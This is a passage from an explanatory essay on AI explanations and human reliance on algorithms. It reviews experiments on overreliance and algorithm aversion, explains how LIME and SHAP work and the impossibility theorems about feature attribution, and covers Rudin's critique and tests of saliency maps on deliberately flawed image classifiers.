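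Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until someone asks for it, warning people about unusual cases, and asking people for their own estimate first. Other researchers have tested the last idea as a general remedy for overreliance. The evidence for warnings comes from ideal conditions. The warning appeared only above flats the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong, and it named the features that made them unusual. An automatic outlier detector would flag many cases the model gets right and miss some it gets wrong, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

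### Do explanations shift trust and responsibility?

Seeing a model's reasons may also make it seem competent, so people correct it less. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect with a post-hoc explanation instead of a visible formula. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. A randomly chosen 102 of them also saw a SHAP explanation, which showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers kept these explanations short to avoid overload.

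The AI was a random forest that was right 98% of the time in testing. The researchers tampered with some of its inputs so that it was right on only half of the cars, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. On average, each person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (harmful reliance) about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times.

The random assignment allows a simple comparison between people with and without explanations. The paper reports a correlation of 0.105 between having an explanation and the number of harmful switches, which works out to about 0.3 more harmful switches per person with explanations. In a sample of 200, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the experiment is weak evidence that explanations did any harm.

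The headline result comes from a mediation analysis, a method for dividing an association into parts that run through other variables. After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the outcome. People with explanations gave higher ratings for transparency. Matschak and colleagues then divided the association between perceived transparency and harmful switches into three paths:

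| Path | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

They conclude that transparency directly reduces harmful reliance, but that people also trust the AI more and feel less responsible, which more than offsets this benefit. They found no such pattern for helpful switches.

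The figures don't establish this mechanism. The researchers randomly assigned the explanation, but not how transparent, competent or responsible people thought the AI was. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches. The "direct reduction" appears only in a comparison of people who gave equal ratings for trust and responsibility, and those people may differ in ways that nobody measured.

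An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Let $T$ be perceived transparency, $M$ trust and $N$ harmful reliance. Suppose that people also differ in a general readiness to go along with machines, $U$, which is unrelated to $T$. The truth is

$$M = T + U, \qquad N = U.$$

Neither transparency nor trust has any effect on harmful reliance, which depends only on $U$. But since $U = M - T$, the data also fit the equation

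$$N = -T + M$$

perfectly. An analyst who measured everything except $U$ would find that transparency directly reduces harmful reliance, with a coefficient of −1, and increases it through trust by exactly the same amount. This is the same pattern that Matschak and colleagues found, a direct benefit cancelled through trust, and here both effects are illusions.

The order of events is also a problem, because participants gave their ratings after making all their decisions, so the decisions could have influenced the ratings. One statement about responsibility was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation." For someone who had often switched to the AI's answer, this would accurately describe what happened. Matschak and colleagues tested some alternative models, including one in which trust and responsibility influence each other, but they report none in which switching influences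 the ratings.

The mechanism is still plausible, and researchers could test it more directly by varying how accountable participants are for their answers. They could tell a random half that they will have to justify their final answers, and show explanations to a random half of each group. If explanations do harm by shifting responsibility to the AI, they should do less harm to people who expect to justify their answers.

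## Stock decisions at a fashion company: a readable rule is overruled more often

Staff at a fashion company were more likely to overrule a rule they could read than an algorithm they couldn't, and the company seems to have lost sales as a result. This is the opposite of the mistake in the apartment-price experiments, where people who saw the formula corrected an overpriced flat less. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at the company and 31 interviews with 14 employees.

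The company was Tapestry, the group behind Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the business school where Kellogg works. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of these decisions, they got advice from a weighted moving average of sales over the previous three weeks:

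$$\text{forecast} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3.$$

Here $s_1$ is last week's sales, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the sales of the two weeks before, and the weights add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a shop sold 12 handbags last week, 5 the week before and 4 the week before that. The forecast is 6 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 8.3. An allocator who thinks last week was a fluke can replace the 12 with a 5, which lowers the forecast to 4.8, and send 5 bags instead of 8. If last week was the start of a trend, the shop will run out.

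For the other half of the decisions, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. The allocators couldn't follow its calculation, so they had no obvious number to replace.

Allocators accepted the model's advice more often than the rule's. When they overruled the rule, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and brought in less revenue. Brown reports the direction of these effects but not the acceptance rates or the size of the losses.

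DeStefano and colleagues base their explanation on the interviews. Both algorithms gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. With the readable rule, allocators made up stories about how its inputs had led to the odd recommendation, then used those stories as grounds for rejecting it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators overestimated how well they understood the causes of sales.

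### What else differed between the two algorithms

The two models also differed in peer involvement. The allocators knew that their peers had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues think this reassured them, and attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of the peers' involvement and a calculation that nobody could question. The experiment can't show how readily allocators would have accepted the opaque model without the peers' involvement, or the readable rule with it.

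Other evidence suggests that involvement itself matters. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a company with drinks vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but were more willing when it included their own forecasts.

The two algorithms may also have differed in accuracy. DeStefano and colleagues describe them as performing at a similar level, and Brown says the losses from overruling appeared in situations where this was true. But a three-week average contains no information about next week's holiday, while the other model could allow for it. An allocator who adds stock before a holiday may be right to overrule the average, and might have no reason to overrule the other model. Some of the gap in acceptance could therefore be good judgement, even if overruling did harm overall.

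The paper has apparently not appeared in a journal. Georgetown University's profile of Tim DeStefano, one of the researchers, still lists it as a paper on SSRN, a site where researchers share work before peer review. Georgetown has also announced a *Harvard Business Review* article based on it.

### Overruling has to fall on the wrong advice

Rejecting good advice is underreliance, the reverse of what happened with the overpriced flat. Overruling advice, whether it is a yes-or-no answer or a quantity, helps only if most of the overruled recommendations were wrong. For quantities, the size and direction of each change also matter.

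Suppose the advice misses the true demand by $e$ and the allocator adds $\delta$ to it, so that the final error is $e + \delta$. Let both average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_\delta$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the allocator's change and the change that was needed, $-e$. The average squared error is then

$$\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_\delta^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_e\sigma_\delta,$$

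which is smaller than the advice's own $\sigma_e^2$ only if

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_\delta}{2\sigma_e}.$$

If the advice is typically off by 4 bags and the allocator typically changes it by 2, the correlation must exceed 0.25 for her changes to reduce the typical error. If she typically changes it by 4, the correlation must exceed 0.5. Changes unrelated to the advice's errors ($\rho = 0$) always make the allocation less accurate, and larger changes do more harm. For example, unrelated changes of 4 bags raise the typical error from 4 to about 5.7.

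The lower sales suggest that the Tapestry allocators didn't meet this condition, but the outcomes Brown lists are one-sided. Stockouts, items sold and revenue all get worse when a shop receives too few bags. None includes the cost of leftover stock in a shop that received too many, although bags that sit unsold in one shop could have been sold in another. If the allocators mostly cut the recommended amounts, these measures would make their decisions look worse than they were.

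People also overrule good advice for reasons that have nothing to do with reading the rule. IESE, a business school, describes how the clothing chain Zara introduced a system that recommended price cuts for clearance sales. In a pilot, managers who followed it raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. After the chain introduced it worldwide, some managers ignored more than half of its recommendations, usually to cut prices sooner or further, and those who departed from it more often earned less. They were used to clearing stock as fast as possible, while the system aimed at revenue. (Managers who ignore advice may also differ in other ways that lower revenue.)

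### The same advice with and without its steps

*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, reports an online experiment that avoids Tapestry's main confound. All the advice came from the same algorithm, and only what participants learned about it varied. The 609 participants ran an imaginary bread shop, deciding each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. For 30 rounds, all but a control group gave their own order, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and chose between the two.

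Some participants got only the recommendation and general information about AI. Others also got an explanation of the reasoning behind the algorithm's design, a decision tree showing step by step how it reached its number, or both. Another group saw the algorithm's running profit beside their own. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half the participants and between 50 and 950 for the rest. The table shows how often people took the recommendation.

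| What people saw with the advice | Steady demand | Variable demand | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information only | 40.1% | 50.1% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning behind the design | 41.7% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| Step-by-step calculation | 29.9% | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| Both the reasoning and the steps | 33.5% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| The algorithm's running profit | 41.2% | 54.8% | 48.2% |

(The paper prints 39.9% as the overall figure for the step-by-step group, but its figures for the two kinds of demand average to 37.9%.)

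People who saw the steps followed the advice less than people with only general information. The difference was significant for those who also read the reasoning (p = 0.015) and borderline for those who saw only the steps (p = 0.074). The reasoning by itself made no noticeable difference. Altintas and colleagues think seeing the steps gave people "computational overconfidence", a belief that they could work out a better order themselves. DeStefano and colleagues inferred something similar from their interviews, though in this study no respected peers had endorsed the opaque version.

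Overruling the algorithm was usually a mistake in this task. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and people would have earned about 10% more on average by always following it. Doing so would have raised profits by 27% when demand was variable but only 3% when it was steady. With the steps alone, acceptance fell more under steady demand, where overruling cost little, but the difference between the two demand conditions could easily have been due to chance.

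### A visible model and the freedom to change it

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithmic predictions, and researchers often find it even where the algorithm does better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In their 2018 follow-up, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its predictions slightly. Those participants knew nothing about how the model worked.

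Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the 2018 study with a different task and added a visible model. Their 280 participants forecast how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. All learned that an additive model was available and that its predictions were off by 80 bikes on average. About half saw the model's curves. Independently of that, participants had to use its predictions unchanged, could shift each one by up to 50 bikes, or could change them freely. Better forecasts earned a bonus of up to £5.

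People in the groups with no freedom or limited freedom chose once, before their 20 forecasts, whether to use the model. Those who declined never saw its predictions. Of those who could shift the predictions, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't (p = 0.003). Of the 97 people who saw the curves, 62 (63.9%) chose the model, compared with 50 of the 83 who didn't see them (60.2%), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.724).

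That doesn't mean the curves had no effect. Only 180 of the 280 participants made this choice, and a 95% interval for a difference between two shares is roughly

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

With these figures, the interval runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points. Visible curves are therefore unlikely to raise use of the model by as much as the 23 points observed for the freedom to adjust. The result is still consistent with a useful gain of 10 points, or with a drop as large as the one in the bread-shop experiment. The true difference would have to be about 20 points for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

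The forecasts themselves hint at a benefit. The table gives the average error in bikes per hour.

| Freedom to change the predictions | Curves visible | Curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Unlimited | 96.6 | 102.7 |

In every row, people who saw the curves did somewhat better, but again the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect this small. If the benefit is real, it may come from learning how temperature and time of day affect rentals, rather than from using the model's advice better. The curves show those effects, which helps even people who rejected the model.

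Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a clearer benefit, probably mostly because it kept them from rejecting the model outright. People who could adjust the predictions without limit still had an average error of 100, worse than the 80 the model was supposed to achieve. But 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some people seem to improve on advice they can see.

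Bohlen and colleagues showed the curves once, before people knew they would have to choose, and didn't check whether anyone studied them. An allocator looks at the rule when its advice seems odd. The bike experiment didn't recreate that situation, because people accepted or declined the model before seeing any of its predictions.

### Learning how the advice turned out

People might judge an algorithm better by seeing its results than by seeing how it works. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared the two in experiments with 800 and 711 people, who predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made each prediction alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the AI's predictions, either across all couples or for that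 couple. Whether or not they saw a chart, some participants learned after each answer what the couple had decided.

Feedback about outcomes increased the weight of advice, which measures how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. The increase was about 0.30 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.27 in the other, both clearly significant. The charts increased it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four estimates was significant. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the charts did not reliably increase trust. A small increase seems more likely than none, because all four estimates are positive, but the result depends on which cases the analysis leaves out.

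Participants were right to trust the AI more, because it predicted better than they did on average. But feedback improved their accuracy only modestly, and the experiments don't show whether it helped them tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. Someone who learns that an AI is usually right has a reason to follow it for every couple, including those it gets wrong.

Allocators can't get such clear feedback. If one sends 5 bags instead of the recommended 8 and the shop sells all 5, she can't tell whether it would have sold the other 3. The bread-shop experiment dealt with this by showing people what the algorithm would have earned. This raised their trust in the algorithm, but they followed its advice in only 3 percentage points more of the rounds than with general information alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

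### When seeing the rule changes behaviour

Seeing how the model worked made people less likely to accept its output in the two studies where they could follow the calculation step by step and had a competing number of their own. The effects of the bike curves and the dating charts were smaller or less certain. The dating bar charts showed which factors mattered but didn't let people redo the calculation, and people who saw the bike curves had no recommendation to dispute.

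This doesn't explain why people tended to defer to the apartment-price formula, although it was simple enough to recalculate. The difference may lie in what people learn from the rule. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom looks like information about Manhattan that most participants lacked. An allocator learns nothing new from a three-week average of sales, and reading it reminds her of what she knows that it leaves out. The bread-shop algorithm also used past sales, which the participants had seen for themselves.

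If that is right, people will defer too much to a readable rule when it seems to reflect more knowledge than they have, and too little when they think they know better. Neither reaction depends on whether the particular recommendation is wrong.

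## What a feature attribution says about one prediction, and what it leaves out

In most of the cases so far, people could see a model's own formula or curves. With a black box, they usually get feature attribution scores instead. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known ways to compute these scores, can work on any model because they only require running it on chosen inputs and recording the outputs.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

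Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple formula if you look only at cases close to the one you want to explain. For a piece of text, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with some of the words deleted at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
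3. Give each copy a weight that is higher the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that uses only a few words to these outputs. The words' weights in the formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain in the copy. $f$ is the black box, $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that rules out formulas with too many words.

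If the black box is far from linear even close to the case, a linear formula won't describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user. Someone also has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting the formula also makes the scores uncertain.

### SHAP: an average over all orders

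SHAP uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to the features of one case. Start from the model's average prediction, reveal the features one at a time, and note how much each one changes the expected prediction. The changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders:

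$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

- $\phi_i$ is the score for feature $i$.
- $F$ is the set of all features, and $|F|$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size.
- $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ have this case's values and the others vary.
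- $S\cup\{i\}$ is the same group with feature $i$ added.
- $n!$ is the number of ways to put $n$ things in order, with $0! = 1$.

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The bracket is the change when $i$ is then revealed.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only feature scores that meet three conditions. The scores and the average prediction must add up to the model's output for the case. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. None of these conditions ensures that a reader can tell what the model would do if a feature changed.

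The definition of $v(S)$ also leaves open how to fill in the hidden features. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods, which differ when features are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model's output is just $x_1$. Consider a case where both are 1. If the hidden feature varies independently of the revealed one, SHAP gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. If the hidden feature takes only values that fit the revealed one, SHAP gives 0.25 to each, although the model never uses $x_2$. The first method avoids this mistake, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur.

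### One explanation for two different models

Two models that behave differently can have the same explanation, even when the features are independent and the scores are exact. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Model A is $x_1 + x_2$, and model B is $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{4}{3}x_1x_2$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
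| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both models average 1, and both predict 2 when the two features are 1. To explain that prediction, SHAP starts at 1. In model A, revealing either feature adds 0.5, whatever the order. In model B, the feature that comes first raises the average to 4/3, a gain of 1/3, and the other one adds 2/3. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its score is

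$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = 0.5.$$

Now suppose the features are two risk factors, and doctors know that either is dangerous alone. Model B has a serious flaw because it ignores each factor unless the other is also present, whereas model A still responds to $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 0. A doctor who sees the explanation for a patient with both factors can't discover the flaw, because the explanation is the same for model A, which is sound.

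The two models' explanations would differ for other patients. For a patient with only $x_2$, SHAP gives that feature +1/2 in model A and +1/6 in model B. An analyst who compared many cases might notice a problem, though the +1/6 is misleading because removing $x_2$ would change nothing.

LIME can also fail to tell the same two models apart. If it tries all four combinations once and multiplies a copy's weight by $q$ for each feature changed, model A's features get weights of 1 whatever $q$ is. Model B's get $\frac{4}{3(1+q)}$, which is also 1 when $q$ is 1/3. The formula would fit model A perfectly and model B imperfectly, so the measure of fit that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend would help here.

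An additive model doesn't have this problem, because it makes its prediction by adding up the contributions it shows. An additive model with pair terms would show model B as a baseline of 1 plus, for this patient, 1/3 from each feature and 1/3 from the pair. SHAP splits the pair's share equally between the two features, so its scores don't show that share separately. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) shows that Shapley values always combine such terms in a similar way. In a model without pair terms there is nothing to split, so SHAP scores computed with independent features match the heights of the centred curves. The chart for one patient may look the same, but the reader of an additive model can also follow each curve to see how a different value would change the prediction.

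### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this weakness is general. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

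SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a reference input to the case. The theorems don't cover LIME, whose scores need not add up in this way.

Imagine a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes a little, for instance whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's credit score. She has only the attribution for this case. Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions. The feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and some baseline cases lie outside the range she is asking about. The possible models must also include ones with either behaviour near the case that continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of moderate size satisfy. (Yes-or-no features have too few values, so models A and B illustrate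 the theorem but are not an instance of it.)

Let sensitivity be the chance that she detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity the chance that she rules it out when the model doesn't, each for the worst possible model. Then, however she uses the attribution,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the model and answers "yes" 30% of the time already gets 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.

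The reason is easiest to see in a credit model that uses only income. Completeness means that income's score equals the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. Changing the model's outputs only at incomes far from hers can give that average any value while leaving the outputs near her income the same. Income can therefore get the same score whether a raise would help her or hurt her. Linearity extends this result to cases with many features, because the possible models include some that depend on only one feature.

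The theorem concerns the worst models in a large class, and training might rarely produce those. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tables and three image collections. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether changing it would matter much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. But the image tests were about single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

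The researchers recommend a more direct approach, which is to run the model many times with the feature changed. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. To tell a feature with no effect from one that can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$ when it changes by up to $\delta$, the user tries $n$ random changes. There are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

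$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance for one feature. For ten features that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

Günther and colleagues consider whether a user can learn anything substantial about a model from an explanation. They start with all the models that make the same prediction for the case, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random noise. SHAP fails this test for decision trees in general but passes it for shallow ones. Developers could make explanations informative by assuring users that the model is simple, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case.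 This is a demanding standard, since an explanation could rule out the one flaw a user is worried about and still leave a set of models just as complex.

### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. This person would trust the refusal only with the first explanation, so whether they accepted it would depend on the method they used.

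The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. One of their datasets came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For a neural network trained on that dataset's seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored the same patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed essentially no correlation (0.001).

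The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. In a linear model with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the gradient is $w_j$, while the SHAP score (for independent features) is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, where $E[x_j]$ is the feature's average. If an applicant has an average income, income gets a SHAP score of zero, even if it has the largest weight in the model. The gradient is large because a raise would help her a lot, and the SHAP score is zero because her present income is the same as the average applicant's.

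Few users seem to choose a method on these grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen people who work with such tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would remove the confusion, but methods that agree can still leave out the same thing, as LIME and SHAP can with model B.

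If two features carry nearly the same information, retraining the model can also change an explanation, just as it can change how an additive model divides an effect between them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no full ranking of the features can then be both faithful to the model and stable. People who supply explanations can also manipulate them to make a model look better than it is.

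### Rudin's case for intelligible models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the black box unnecessary, so an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some cases, and the user doesn't know which. It may also use features that the model doesn't. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record without using race. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the model's outputs and give a defendant a false reason for the prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

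Other explanations give too little detail to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Rudin also denies that intelligible models are usually less accurate on tables with meaningful features. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error. She suspects that accurate intelligible models often exist because, when data are limited, many models perform about equally well, and a large enough set of them is likely to include a simple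 one.

She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an intelligible model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate intelligible models are on the same task.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong seems too strong. SHAP's score of 0.5 is exactly correct for what SHAP measures in both model A and model B, but users need to know something else. Rudin also expects intelligible models to reveal flaws that black boxes hide, but readers still have to notice those flaws, and the data scientists who accepted an income spike at age 38 missed one.

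### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's argument is weakest for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself and there is no obvious curve to draw. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but points to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. These networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, and the comparisons are part of the calculation. But a neural network still determines what counts as similar, so a user can see which parts matched without knowing why. Even on data in tables, the newest black boxes are often more accurate than additive models, and her ban wouldn't apply in those cases.

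Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues similarly that, in science, carefully bounded approximations can help people understand the world even if they don't fully describe the model. These are reasons to test explanations for each use, but they don't answer the theorems, which concern what a user can be sure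 of from the attribution alone.

Researchers have also tried to repair the methods. One option is to show pair terms separately, which would distinguish model B from model A, but even ten features have 45 pairs. Another is to test which methods are faithful. A common test deletes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which deleting the top 20% of words under either of two methods lowered the output by 72%, while deleting words at random lowered it by 88%. He and colleagues instead gradually train a model to respond to a known mark in its inputs and check whether the explanations increasingly point to the mark. Some methods do well on this test, and they found that choosing a method this way made models easier to debug.

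Attributions may also be good enough to raise a suspicion that someone can check. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader can see that something is wrong without knowing exactly how the classifier uses the word, and can confirm it by deleting the word and running the classifier again. Counting words by topic would also have exposed the problem, if anyone had thought to look at header words. But a low attribution score for "Posting" wouldn't have shown that the classifier ignored it.

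## Looking for planted flaws in image classifiers

LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on header words. Researchers have planted such flaws, as Kaur and colleagues did in the census data, to test how reliably explanations reveal them. Most of these experiments use image classifiers and saliency maps. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heat map over a picture. The strongest colours mark the pixels or regions with the highest scores.

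### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four bugs in neural networks and tried more than a dozen attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on those networks.

| Bug | What the researchers did | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest | The methods gave weight to the background |
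| Mislabelled training images | Swapped 10% of the labels | Maps looked much the same with the right and the wrong label |
| Re-initialised layers | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the top layer | Some methods' maps hardly changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things | Some maps looked like those of a network trained on clothing |

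The network trained on the spurious backgrounds could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Maps for pictures of an animal on its background scored 0.78 to 0.98 when compared with maps for the background alone.

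For mislabelled images, the maps from a network trained with the right label and one trained with the wrong label had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, perhaps because a dog occupies the same part of the picture whatever its label. For the clothing pictures, a quick look at the maps can mislead. With one gradient method, the map from a network trained on everyday photographs had a similarity of 0.57 to the map from the right network, but the two maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

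### Why some maps ignore the upper layers

The upper layers of an image network turn simple features such as edges into a decision. Randomising them ruins the classifier, so a map of its reasons should change too. But the maps hardly changed with several methods that modify back-propagation, such as Guided Backpropagation. These methods start with a score at the output and pass it back through the layers to the pixels, mostly adding up positive signals and dropping negative ones. In simplified form, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix:

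$$r_0 = M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L\, r_L.$$

Here $r_L$ holds the scores at the top, $M_1$ belongs to the lowest layer and $r_0$ is the finished map. If all the entries in the matrices are positive, the product of many of them comes close to $u v^{\top}$, a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector $u$. The map is then

$$r_0 \approx (v^{\top} r_L)\,u.$$

The part in brackets is a single number, which makes the whole map brighter or darker. Rescaling the map for display removes this difference in brightness. The pattern $u$ depends almost entirely on the lower layers.

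An invented example with two pixels, in which every layer uses the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, shows how fast this happens. Starting from (1, 0), three layers give (2, 1), (5, 3) and (13, 8). Starting from (0, 1), they give (1, 1), (3, 2) and (8, 5). The starting signals had nothing in common, but the final ratios of first entry to second are 1.63 and 1.60. Adebayo and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that such methods converge in this way. Ordinary gradients keep the negative entries, so their maps needn't converge.

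### Testers who went by the labels

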